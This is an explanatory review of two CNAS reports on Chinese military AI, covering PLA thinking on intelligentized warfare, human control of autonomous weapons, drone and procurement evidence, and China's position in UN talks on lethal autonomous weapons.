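# CNAS Research on Chinese Military AI and Strategy, 2017 to 2019

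## What did Washington know about Chinese military AI before the reports?

Between 2017 and 2019, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, published two studies of China's ambitions in artificial intelligence (AI). Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) examined how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, hoped to use AI in war. Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (February 2019) covered Chinese policy and industry more broadly. Both were widely read in government and the press when Americans were starting to talk about AI as a contest with China.

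By the time Kania's report appeared in November 2017, the Pentagon had built a strategy around AI, partly with China in mind. A commission that advises Congress had heard testimony on Chinese military robots, and Beijing's national AI plan was available in English. The main thing American officials lacked was an account of what Chinese officers were writing on the subject.

### CNAS and its funders

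Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It is small, with 45 to 50 full-time staff and a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal 2023, according to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but its people move in and out of senior government jobs. Robert Work, a retired Marine colonel and former undersecretary of the Navy, is the most relevant example. He ran CNAS in 2013 and 2014, then served as deputy secretary of defence until 2017. He returned to CNAS that September as a distinguished senior fellow (CNAS, 2017), two months before Kania's report came out.

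Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon policy official, directed the think tank's technology programme. In July 2017 he took charge of a new project on AI and conflict. Urwitz (2017) described it in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* as a study of how AI would change warfare and the balance of power. Allen joined the project as an adjunct fellow. In March 2018 it gained a task force, with Work as co-chair and Allen and Kania on the research team. The members listed by CNAS (2018) included academics and people from the arms maker BAE Systems, the network company Cisco and SparkCognition, an AI firm that was also a partner in the venture.

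Critics think CNAS is too close to the government and defence contractors. The Center for International Policy, a research group, added up what both gave to fifty American think tanks from 2014 to 2019. CNAS came second with $8.9 million, far behind the RAND Corporation, which received more than $1 billion, nearly all of it from the government. *American Primacy On The Menu For Big Industry Donors At CNAS* (2021), an article in Responsible Statecraft, pointed out that CNAS received the most from contractors alone. The article drew on research by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, which identified 29 defence companies among CNAS's donors. Northrop Grumman was the largest by far, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also gave. In the most awkward example, a CNAS paper urged the military to spend tens of billions of dollars on additional B-21 bombers without telling readers that Northrop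 Grumman, which builds them, was a major donor.

InfluenceWatch lists Northrop Grumman and the State Department among CNAS's donors of $500,000 or more in fiscal 2020. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts contractor donations to CNAS in 2024 at $1.42 million, the second-highest figure among think tanks that disclose their donors. The Pentagon also placed senior officers at CNAS as fellows, at least until 2026, when a memorandum, *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values*, listed two CNAS places among 93 fellowships the department was cancelling.

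A CNAS spokesman, Cole Stevens, answered the criticism by citing the donor list on its website and its policy on intellectual independence. Under that policy, CNAS keeps sole editorial control of its work and accepts gifts of $250 or more only on that written condition. It also takes no institutional positions, so the views on Chinese AI in its publications are those of the individual authors, Kania and Allen. Flournoy had acknowledged in 2014 that "every funder has intent" and said think tank managers must keep that bias out of the analysis.

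The examples in Responsible Statecraft concern bombers, private security contractors and crude oil exports, not the two China studies. In those examples, CNAS papers recommended things their donors wanted without disclosing the connection. That is a fair complaint, but it does not show that a donor dictated a conclusion, and the article leaves open whether companies pay for views or support people who already hold them. For a reader of the AI reports, Work's presence is probably more relevant. He had spent much of his time at the Pentagon arguing that AI would decide the next military competition, and he was now among the people studying whether China agreed.

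### The Third Offset

Work had been arguing for the Third Offset, a strategy to keep the American military lead through AI, autonomy and related technology. Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defence, set it out in 2014, according to Cohen's CNN article *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (2017). Work explained it at two CNAS events in 2015, first in the speech *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* and again, at length, that December.

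In Pentagon usage, an offset is a way to cancel an enemy's advantage without matching it in kind. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work described two earlier offsets. In the 1950s, the United States answered the Soviet Union's larger armies in Europe with battlefield nuclear weapons. That threat lost its credibility once the Soviets had a comparable nuclear arsenal, so in the 1970s the Pentagon turned to conventional weapons accurate enough to do much the same job. The second offset gave the United States about 25 years of easy superiority. Work argued that this lead was eroding by 2015 because at least two large states were funding guided weapons to match America's, while the Pentagon had focused on the Middle East for fourteen years.

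Several internal reviews over eighteen months had looked for a replacement, and the idea that kept coming up was to combine people and machines. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) quotes Work's short version: advances in AI and autonomy would open "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming". In the December speech he broke this into five parts:

- learning systems that sift intelligence for warning signs, or react where people are too slow, as in missile and cyber defence;
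- machines that help commanders decide, as the F-35 pilot's helmet does by merging data into one picture;
- wearable electronics and other aids for individual soldiers;
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together;
- semi-autonomous weapons, linked by a network and hardened against jamming and cyber attack.

Work said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed. He expected the 2017 budget to include about $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations.

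American planners had known that the Soviets could not copy the microelectronics behind the second offset. This plan made China a much more pressing subject because it relied on AI, which private companies were driving and anyone could buy. Work therefore expected only a head start over "fast followers" rather than a lasting advantage, and he called for American intelligence agencies to scout for new technology around the world.

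Yet Work had very little to say about Chinese military AI, though he considered China a more enduring challenge than Russia. His speech contains only one statement of fact on the subject, that "China is investing heavily in robotics and autonomy". He had more on Russia, where he could quote the chief of the general staff on robot units. Work also guessed that authoritarian governments would drift towards fully automated weapons because they distrust their own people. He based this on how Soviet planners had thought about their strike systems decades earlier. It may have been a good guess, but nobody could test it without reading what the PLA wrote.

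### Beijing's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan. Four China specialists, including Kania, published an English translation within two weeks. The plan has three stages, each with a target for the size of the AI industry (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*).

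| By | Aim for Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China the main centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, calculated that even the 2020 target meant a tenfold increase in three years. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), he also noted that the line between "core" and "related" industries is unclear, so the headline figures are better read as ambitions than as forecasts. In its plan, the State Council acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries and lacked, among other things, original results in basic theory, core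 algorithms and high-end chips.

The text describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and calls for it to strengthen national defence, but most of it is about factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly. One paragraph deals directly with military use. It calls for AI to support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania took to cover planning, simulation and war-gaming. The paragraph gives no funding figures or dates.

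The same paragraph falls under the heading of military-civil fusion, which the translators call "military-civilian integration". This is China's national strategy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military work. Kania described it as an effort to build standing links among the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities, so that an advance in one could serve the others. The State Council also wanted defence AI to find civilian uses. In 2017 it was still instructing officials to "establish mechanisms" for regular contact between universities, companies and the arms industry, which suggests that much of the fusion had yet to happen. Few people in Washington followed the subject then. Kania and a co-author, Lorand Laskai, recalled it as "once a niche topic of study" in a passage that Erickson (2021) reprints in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*.

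China's July 2017 AI plan could be read as military or commercial, and specialists leaned towards the commercial reading. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) set the plan alongside a "surge of showmanship and investment" in Chinese business. Ding judged that economic benefit was the main immediate motive. He also cautioned against treating July 2017 as the beginning, since city governments and companies had already been making their own AI plans, and Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund a month earlier. Two professors who advised on the plan traced the official mood to what they called China's "Sputnik moment", the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program in March 2016.

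### Who was reading the PLA?

Washington could learn from the national plan that Beijing wanted military AI, but hardly anything about how the PLA meant to fight with it. Anyone who wanted to know that had to read military journals, officers' speeches and technical papers in Chinese. Kania was unusually well placed to do this because she was fluent in Mandarin, had studied in Beijing and had written her Harvard thesis on PLA thinking about information warfare.

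In February 2017, while an analyst at a consultancy called the Long Term Strategy Group, she testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), she told the commissioners that the PLA already had a range of aerial drones in service but was only starting to experiment with underwater ones. Her subtitle used the PLA term "intelligentized" warfare, meaning the stage the PLA expects next, in which AI is central to military power. The PLA calls the stage before it "informatized" warfare, which is organised around information technology and networks.

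Articles for a wider audience followed. Kania's June 2017 piece for The Strategy Bridge, an online journal of military affairs, took its title, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, from three steps in Chinese thinking about modernisation: digitise, network, then make intelligent. She wrote that the PLA was "in the early stages of speculation and experimentation", and repeated that sentence almost word for word in the CNAS report. An article in The National Interest, *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*, had a less cautious headline, which forecast who would be ahead, although the text was largely about the PLA's expectation that AI "will" change the character of warfare. By November Kania had changed "will" to "could".

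In July 2017, the month CNAS started its AI project, Harvard's Belfer Center published a study of AI and national security by Allen and Taniel Chan. Urwitz introduced Allen as someone who had just finished "a major report on AI and international security". Allen was then focused on the technology and what it meant for states in general, and China became his main topic later.

Kania was one of a small group studying Chinese military AI. Three weeks after her testimony, Jonathan Ray of the research firm Defense Group Inc. appeared before the same commission. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Ray (2017) also reported what Chinese military planners believed about unmanned systems. The wider discussion had barely begun. In March 2018, the opening speaker at CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* remarked that people were talking less about AI in national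 security than about AI in medicine, transport or finance. Secrecy explains only part of the gap in Washington's knowledge. Kania called the military side of China's AI effort "relatively opaque", yet she built a whole report from open sources, much of it from official plans, press reports and journal articles. The gap also existed because few people had both the ability and a reason to read that material.

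Chinese specialists paid far closer attention to the United States. Kania found that PLA researchers tracked the Third Offset carefully and that it considerably influenced their first ideas about AI in war. Ding found that Chinese civilian planners also used American AI strategy as a reference point for their own. He thought this might be because China saw AI partly as a two-sided competition, or because the United States could shape what China did.

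Work told his CNAS audience in 2015 that the Pentagon would "reveal to deter", showing some of its new capabilities to discourage rivals. PLA officers were watching, and concluded that they should study AI too. When American analysts read Chinese military journals in 2017 to learn what the PLA thought about AI, part of what they found was a response to the Pentagon's own speeches.

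## What did "Battlefield Singularity" argue, and has it held up?

In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania argued that the PLA no longer wanted merely to catch up with the American military. Since the 1990s it had focused on weapons that exploit weaknesses in American forces. AI now offered it a chance at leapfrog development, which means gaining an advantage by skipping a generation of technology in which a rival has invested heavily. Nine years later, the PLA is openly pursuing most of the uses of AI that Kania listed, but outsiders still know very little about how well they work.

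### What Kania read

Kania used official plans, press reports, journals, technical papers and patents. She also spoke to PLA academics and visited the Military Museum in Beijing, where an exhibit showed a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. She defined AI broadly to include machine learning, older expert systems (which follow rules that people have written), drone swarms and the ways people work with robots.

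She called her analysis "somewhat speculative" and wrote that open sources could not show how sophisticated the reported systems were. She found no formal PLA strategy for AI and warned that technical officers and commanders probably disagreed about it. She also watched for publicity aimed at foreigners, pointing out that a missile designer's promise of "a very high level of AI" in future cruise missiles had appeared in English. She did not discuss one weakness in her own sourcing: for several projects the PLA was funding, she only offered in the endnotes to supply the sources on request.

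### From a game of Go to a theory of war

The argument in "Battlefield Singularity" starts with PLA writers' worry that AI would open another "generational gap". The PLA had already struggled to keep up when information technology transformed American forces.

Kania found that AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol at Go was shaping the PLA's ideas about AI, although the PLA had usually drawn its lessons from other countries' wars. Researchers from the PLA's leading academies met to discuss what the match meant for military command. Two writers in the newspaper PLA Daily compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. If a program could out-plan the best human player, perhaps it could help plan a campaign. By August 2016, the Joint Staff Department, which oversees operations, was writing about AI's "tremendous potential" in command.

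The comparison is weak because both Go players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A commander has patchy information about an enemy who may do something new. PLA researchers knew this, and complained that they lacked the data to train such systems. But the PLA had no recent experience of combat, so simulations and games mattered more to it than to an army that had been fighting.

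Officers made these hopes part of the theory of intelligentized warfare. Networks had given commanders more data than they could use. AI would sort that data, combine reports from different sensors and suggest plans much faster than a human staff could. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi ran the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the PLA. He warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and expected AI to change how units were organised, equipped and used.

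Military-civil fusion was supposed to speed this up by giving the PLA easy access to private companies' work. The speech-recognition company iFlytek had received a licence in 2014 to supply the military, and a PLA department had used cameras from the surveillance company Hikvision to record and analyse exercises. Kania thought this could give China an advantage over the Pentagon, which had an uneasy relationship with Silicon Valley. She also saw reasons for doubt, because the PLA preferred to buy from state arms companies, private ones had trouble meeting military standards, and some might not want the work.

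Kania was right about the importance of intelligentization. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had called for faster progress on it in October 2017, and the 14th Five-Year Plan later made it a goal for the military. In July 2026, Xi told the Politburo that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). In November 2026, PLA Daily was still publishing explanations of how AI was reshaping war.

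It is much less clear what the term commits the PLA to. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined obstacles that Chinese experts had described. It found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare and had deliberately kept the definition vague. Kania later acknowledged that PLA writers used the term inconsistently.

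### The battlefield singularity

The title refers to a point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions. The idea builds on the "OODA loop", an American model in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts. A fighter who completes the loop faster can act before the opponent has understood the situation. If AI makes the loop short enough, a person who has to approve each action becomes the slowest part of the system.

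Commanders would then have to move from being in the loop, where they approve each action, to being on the loop, where they supervise and can intervene. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and kept ultimate authority.

Kania attributed this idea to "certain PLA thinkers", but the four endnotes supporting the passages that describe it all lead to one article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. The article appeared on a military news site on 18 March 2016, three days after AlphaGo's match with Lee ended. Kania also cited two other authors who had written about the challenge AI posed to military command, but she named nobody else who expected a singularity. By 2021 she had cautioned that she did not consider Chen's article official or entirely authoritative, although she believed that similar views recurred in more authoritative writing.

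The report also goes further than Chen did. In Kania's account of Chen's article, a human still supervises, but in her executive summary she suggested that the PLA might be less averse than the United States to taking humans "out of the loop" altogether. She qualified this later in the text, writing that the PLA probably had no consensus on the question and was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon. Readers who remember only the title and the summary will think Chinese military thinking is bolder than the evidence supports.

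### Would the PLA trust machines more than its officers?

Kania thought the PLA's command culture could push it in either direction. Senior officers tend to keep decisions for themselves and distrust their subordinates. Digital networks have made this worse, because a general can now bypass several levels of command and direct a single unit, a practice the PLA calls "skip-echelon command". Such a general may trust software more than a badly trained captain, and may also see it as a way around the PLA's long-standing difficulty in recruiting and training skilled people.

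But leaders who will not delegate to people may not want to delegate to algorithms either. The Central Military Commission keeps missiles and other strategic weapons under its own control. The PLA also serves the Communist Party rather than the state, so an unpredictable machine is a political risk. Kania's example was Tencent, which had shut down two chatbots after they criticised the party. And since advanced systems often need better-trained operators, AI might not solve the personnel problem. She concluded that it was too early to tell which tendency would prevail. That was reasonable in 2017, but it means almost anything the PLA did next would fit her analysis.

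There is now evidence for both halves of this argument. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, the notices in which the PLA invites companies to bid for work. They concluded that the PLA is especially interested in decision-support software because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps. Senior officers are still making the case for such software. In August 2026 the Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that the head of the PLA's Army Engineering University had called in the journal *China Military Science* for algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

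Yet the PLA's official position is that a human commander decides. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles for phrases about AI and command. The number that explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, outpacing a 2.6-fold increase in articles about AI. Keyword counts from an official newspaper show what the leadership is willing to print, but not what officers privately think or how much freedom the PLA gives its machines.

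PLA Daily's writers do accept that commanders may hand over limited tasks to machines if they can still intervene. This is close to Chen's idea of a human on the loop. It does not support the suggestion that the PLA would be more willing than the Americans to remove the human.

Recent purges have made the problem of trust worse. By January 2026 Xi had lost five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, including the last two with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI arise because Xi does not fully trust his army's competence. This fits Kania's account well, but it is an interpretation of Xi's motives, and the purges do not show that software now makes decisions that generals used to make.

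### How strong was the evidence of progress?

The most eye-catching evidence in the 2017 report was about drone swarms. The state-owned electronics company CETC flew 67 small fixed-wing drones together in November 2016 and 119 in June 2017. Chinese media reported both flights as records. State media also showed a computer animation of a swarm destroying a missile launcher. Flying in formation is an achievement in coordination, but it doesn't show whether the drones could find a target for themselves or keep working while an enemy jammed their communications.

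In September 2017 an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat leading human teams 7 to 1 in a war-gaming final at the PLA's National Defence University. Kania used the result to support her view that the PLA would use AI in training and simulation, which seems fair. Like AlphaGo's victory, the result is limited as evidence about real command, because a war-game also runs on rules written in advance.

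The third example came closest to military use. Liu Zhong, a researcher at the National University of Defence Technology, had worked since 2006 on software to help commanders plan. By December 2015 his team had reportedly finished an advanced system and supplied it to some units, at least as an experiment. Chinese media praised it as an "external brain". Kania acknowledged that she lacked detailed information about what it could do, but thought it showed that the PLA "could be on track" to achieve such advances. This was a generous reading, since her sources included admiring profiles of Liu in the state press.

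Kania's overall verdict on China was also inconsistent. In the executive summary she wrote that China "presently continues to lag behind the United States" in cutting-edge research. She cited LinkedIn data showing 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States and 50,000 in China. In one sentence of her conclusion, she wrote both that the United States remained ahead and that China had become "a true peer competitor".

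She may have been thinking about the trend. Chinese teams had dominated a well-known image-recognition contest in 2016 and 2017, and Chinese researchers had about as many papers accepted at a major AI conference as Americans did. But China could be close enough to worry the United States without being its equal. In 2026, Probasco and colleagues described China's AI as world-class but still behind the United States in frontier models. They added that better American models would not guarantee a better-equipped American military.

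Kania was more careful in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). The PLA's dictionary had defined an "AI weapon" in 2011 as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition, although some systems came close. She wrote that nobody could judge the maturity of Chinese systems with high confidence, partly because a remotely controlled vehicle and an autonomous one can look identical.

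In 2017 she had found little discussion of law and ethics among PLA writers. By 2020 she found some military scientists discussing both, along with safety, though the PLA had published nothing about how it tested autonomous weapons.

Chinese diplomacy gave Kania less reason for optimism. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that met several criteria, including that they killed indiscriminately and that nobody could switch them off once they had started. Kania pointed out that no military seemed to want such a weapon, so China could support the ban and continue developing the autonomous weapons it did want. She had warned in 2017 that China's diplomatic position and the PLA's conduct might diverge.

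### What Kania recommended

Kania made three groups of recommendations to the American government:

- **Understand the PLA.** The Pentagon should pay for research on Chinese military AI and run war-games between forces with different command cultures.
- **Compete over the long term.** The government should fund basic research, attract talented people, work more closely with private companies and screen Chinese investment in sensitive technology.
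- **Reduce the risk of accidents and escalation.** The Pentagon should study how AI might affect a crisis, test systems for reliability, look for ways they could fail, consider "circuit breakers" and support unofficial or semi-official talks with China.

She had little faith in technology controls on their own, because knowledge spreads and China was getting better at developing its own technology. She worried more that Washington would neglect research. The Trump administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems by 10 percent, to $175 million. She thought an outright ban on autonomous weapons was infeasible, but that the great powers had a common interest in avoiding a war none of them intended.

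The case for talks has grown stronger as decision-support software has spread. In 2026, Probasco and colleagues also recommended talks, because a government that relies too much on such software could misread a crisis. They did not expect a binding agreement.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Official plans and speeches are a weak guide to what an army does. An earlier CSET study called high-level plans "poor indicators of AI development in practice". Kania had read well beyond such plans, but much of her evidence was still what Chinese officers and companies said about themselves. CSET's researchers later studied purchasing, first in Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) and then in the much larger collection of purchase requests from 2023 and 2024.

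Those requests match Kania's list closely. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA had asked for software to combine sensor data, recognise targets, detect submarines and defend networks. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Kania had also expected the PLA to use data about individuals in psychological warfare. The PLA later requested a deepfake system that would collect material in at least ten languages, as well as tools to find people's psychological vulnerabilities.

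Many of the requests targeted American strengths, especially at sea and in space. This supports Kania's prediction that the PLA would keep looking for weak points even as it tried to innovate. Probasco and colleagues report that the Pentagon now describes China's "core operational concept" as using AI to help find and strike weak points in an enemy's military systems.

Military-civil fusion has also made some progress. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined how the PLA draws on civilian AI, and the requests show the PLA seeking companies beyond the traditional arms industry. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of models from DeepSeek, a private AI company. But many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest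 companies.

Kania's claim that the PLA would take a distinctive path looks weaker. In 2017 she contrasted its interest in AI for high-level command with the American military's narrower, more immediate projects. Since then the United States, Israel and Ukraine have all built AI systems to support military decisions, so the PLA's interest in them is no longer unusual, although it may have unusual reasons for wanting them.

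None of this shows how much AI the PLA is using, because a product it requests may never be delivered, may not work or may never be adopted by a unit. Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues took them mainly as signs of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems, although secret contracts would not have appeared in their data.

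The PLA does have more hardware to display. Its September 2025 parade prominently featured drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spectators could not tell how much those machines could do without a human operator.

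## What did "Understanding China's AI Strategy" find, and has it held up?

*Understanding China's AI Strategy* (Allen, 2019) relied much more on conversation than Kania's work, which drew mainly on documents. Allen made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 and set out what he learned in sixteen judgments. His account of China's weaknesses has held up well, especially his view that the United States and China would compete over computer chips. But he was too confident about how much the Chinese state was spending and how quickly its chipmakers would catch up.

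### What four trips could show

Allen went to two security conferences in Beijing, an investor conference in Hong Kong and a fact-finding tour of Shenzhen. Tsinghua University was a host of the first Beijing conference, and the PLA's Academy of Military Science was a host of the second. He met diplomats, heads of military AI research organisations, government think tank scholars and company executives, some of whom spoke anonymously.

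Some of what Allen heard would probably never have appeared in an official document. A senior scholar at a PLA think tank said he favoured something like arms control for military robots and AI in cybersecurity, but thought it would be unusually hard to enforce because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is difficult to monitor. Allen could also check company claims by asking around. SenseTime, a leading Chinese computer-vision firm, was proud of Parrots, its software for building AI systems, but none of the computer scientists he met outside the company had heard of it.

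Officials may have been selective in what they told Allen, a visiting American analyst. They may well have known who he was, since a Chinese government think tank had summarised his 2017 Harvard study in a white paper that September. His most prominent source on the dangers of AI was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. In a footnote, Allen wrote that she played an important role in advancing Chinese interests before American think tank audiences. He also admitted that any generalisation about China's leadership would oversimplify, but he still based several judgments on what "China's leadership" believes. Readers can't check the anonymous remarks, though for Xi's own views he used published speeches.

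The sixteen judgments fall into five groups.

| Subject | Judgments | Allen's main conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-race worries | 3 | Chinese officials fear an AI arms race and want international norms |
| Military use | 1, 4, 5, 6 | Leaders consider AI critical to military power, expect its use to grow and see a chance to leapfrog the United States |
| Strengths | 7, 8 | China has nearly caught up in research and products, with help from foreign technology and partners |
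| Weaknesses | 2, 9, 10, 15 | China depends on foreign technology, lacks top talent and may have a financial bubble |
| Chips | 11, 12, 13, 14, 16 | Chips will be the focus of competition, China's prospects are good, and commercial success will help its military |

### An arms race that nobody wanted

In July 2018 Fu Ying told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that countries should cooperate "to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". Other officials made similar points to Allen in private. One worried that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers. Others feared that AI would make it easier to misread an opponent and escalate by accident.

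The best evidence that these worries were real is probably the white paper that summarised Allen's earlier work. It urged the Chinese government to avoid AI arms races, and it was written in Chinese for a domestic audience. Fu Ying's speech is weaker evidence because she was addressing foreigners.

Three months later, at the Xiangshan Forum, Allen heard a very different view from Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the state arms company NORINCO. Zeng predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. He also said that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields and that an "AI cluster" might replace the human-dominated command structure. Allen presented this as what both NORINCO and China expected, and noted that it fitted the PLA's talk of intelligentized warfare. But NORINCO sells weapons, so Zeng had a reason to call autonomous weapons inevitable.

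People still do the fighting, so Zeng was wrong about that. Whether autonomous weapons are now common depends on the definition. Nicole van Rooijen of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots said in November 2026 that armies were using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, including AI that helps with targeting. As of 2020, Kania had found no direct proof that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

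### The Blowfish A2

Allen's main example of an autonomous weapon already on sale was the Blowfish A2, a 38-kilogram helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan. He reported that Ziyan had sold it to the United Arab Emirates, citing AFP's *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (2018). A company representative at an air show had told AFP that Abu Dhabi was a customer and that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks, and had offered to add an AK-47 or a machine gun to the drone.

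Allen dates these talks to "November 2019", nine months after publication, in both the web version on the CNAS site and the PDF. AFP published its story on 9 November 2018, so he got the year wrong.

The evidence for autonomy is a more serious problem. Allen wrote that Chinese companies were selling drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy", but he took his description of the Blowfish's capabilities from Ziyan's website. Kania's later caution about judging Chinese systems applies to such advertising. Ziyan's brochure and website show that the company wanted to sell an armed autonomous drone, and AFP's story shows that it had found a buyer, but none of these sources shows that the drone could choose a target.

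The evidence is much stronger for the wider claim that China exports armed drones. *Wings Along the BRI*, by Alden, Krol and colleagues, counted 70 Chinese armed drones in Saudi Arabia and 40 in the Emirates. Allen acknowledged that many drones at the time still relied mainly on remote control.

"Understanding China's AI Strategy" did not conclude that Chinese officials were lying about their fears. Governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them, and American officials could have said the same things about AI in 2018 while funding the Third Offset.

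### What China offered to ban

Allen thought the strongest sign of insincerity was China's position at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons in April 2018. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a disarmament group's record of the meeting, China wanted any definition of such weapons to include five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
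- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It evolves by learning from its surroundings, in ways people did not expect.

A drone that its owner could call back would fall outside this definition, even if it picked its own targets. Allen called the definition "bizarrely narrow" and, like Kania, thought the ban would not require China to give up anything.

He got one detail wrong when he wrote that China's position paper supported a worldwide ban. Kania had pointed out in an article for Lawfare, a national security site, that it did not. The Chinese delegation announced its support for a ban a few days later, on 13 April. As she reported in CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the delegation stressed that it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, which would have left China free to develop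 them. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

China's position has barely changed since. In a working paper for the same talks, China (2022) divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems, and the unacceptable ones had the same five characteristics. In the text published by the United Nations (2022), China suggested following the example of the protocol on blinding laser weapons for any system with all five characteristics. It would accept other systems if they were reliable, under control and consistent with international law.

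China was not the main obstacle when the talks reached their decisive stage at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Most governments there wanted to negotiate a binding agreement by 2028, but Russia and the United States weakened the text until it no longer contained the word "negotiate" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

### Would China leapfrog the United States?

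A common example of leapfrogging is the mobile phone, which spread fastest in some countries that had few landlines. Allen also gave the example of China, where few people had credit cards, so shoppers went straight to paying by phone.

In the military version, past American success is a disadvantage. The United States has spent heavily on aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and precision weapons, and many companies and politicians have an interest in keeping them. A Chinese scholar told Allen that Washington would therefore spend too much on maintaining old systems and too little on new ones that could make them obsolete. The PLA had fewer good systems to protect, and China's military budget had tripled in ten years, so it could afford to experiment. Allen's example was the long-range robot submarine, which might threaten a carrier group at a fraction of the group's cost.

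Allen overstated how official this idea was. He wrote that China's 2017 AI plan identified AI as a "historic opportunity" for leapfrogging in national security technology. The sentence he quoted in his footnote mentions national security, but the leapfrogging it describes is in the whole country's competitiveness. The clear statement of the idea in military terms came from Zeng, the arms executive.

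There isn't much sign so far that China has leapfrogged the United States. Hsieh, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, agrees that AI has given the PLA a "window of opportunity" but concludes that China still lags in military AI, partly because of American limits on technology. China has also kept building the expensive platforms that, under the leapfrogging theory, it was supposed to skip, including its third aircraft carrier, commissioned in November 2025. Because it is buying both old and new systems, China is catching up in the ordinary way, though the theory may still prove right about robot submarines.

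Allen also described two new PLA research centres, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, each with more than 100 staff. In both versions of his report, he placed their parent institute under the National University of Defense Technology. In testimony to Congress's China commission in 2019, Kania put the AI centre under the Academy of Military Science, which is probably correct. Allen notes in a footnote that the AI centre's director was also a professor at the university, which may explain the confusion.

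### Two giants, one of them short of experts

Chinese officials believed China had largely caught up in AI. A Tsinghua University study from July 2018 called AI a race of "two giants" and ranked China first in research papers, patents and venture capital. Allen accepted that China was in the top group but added that many "Chinese" achievements were international. More than half of China's AI papers had foreign co-authors. DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the consumer drone market, wrote its flight software in California and bought about 35 percent of its parts, by value, from the United States.

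Jeffrey Ding gave the same commission a more cautious assessment in June 2019. According to CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI*, he said that the United States led in foundational AI and that China had done comparatively well in business applications. The Tsinghua rankings do not contradict this, since they mostly measure how much China produced.

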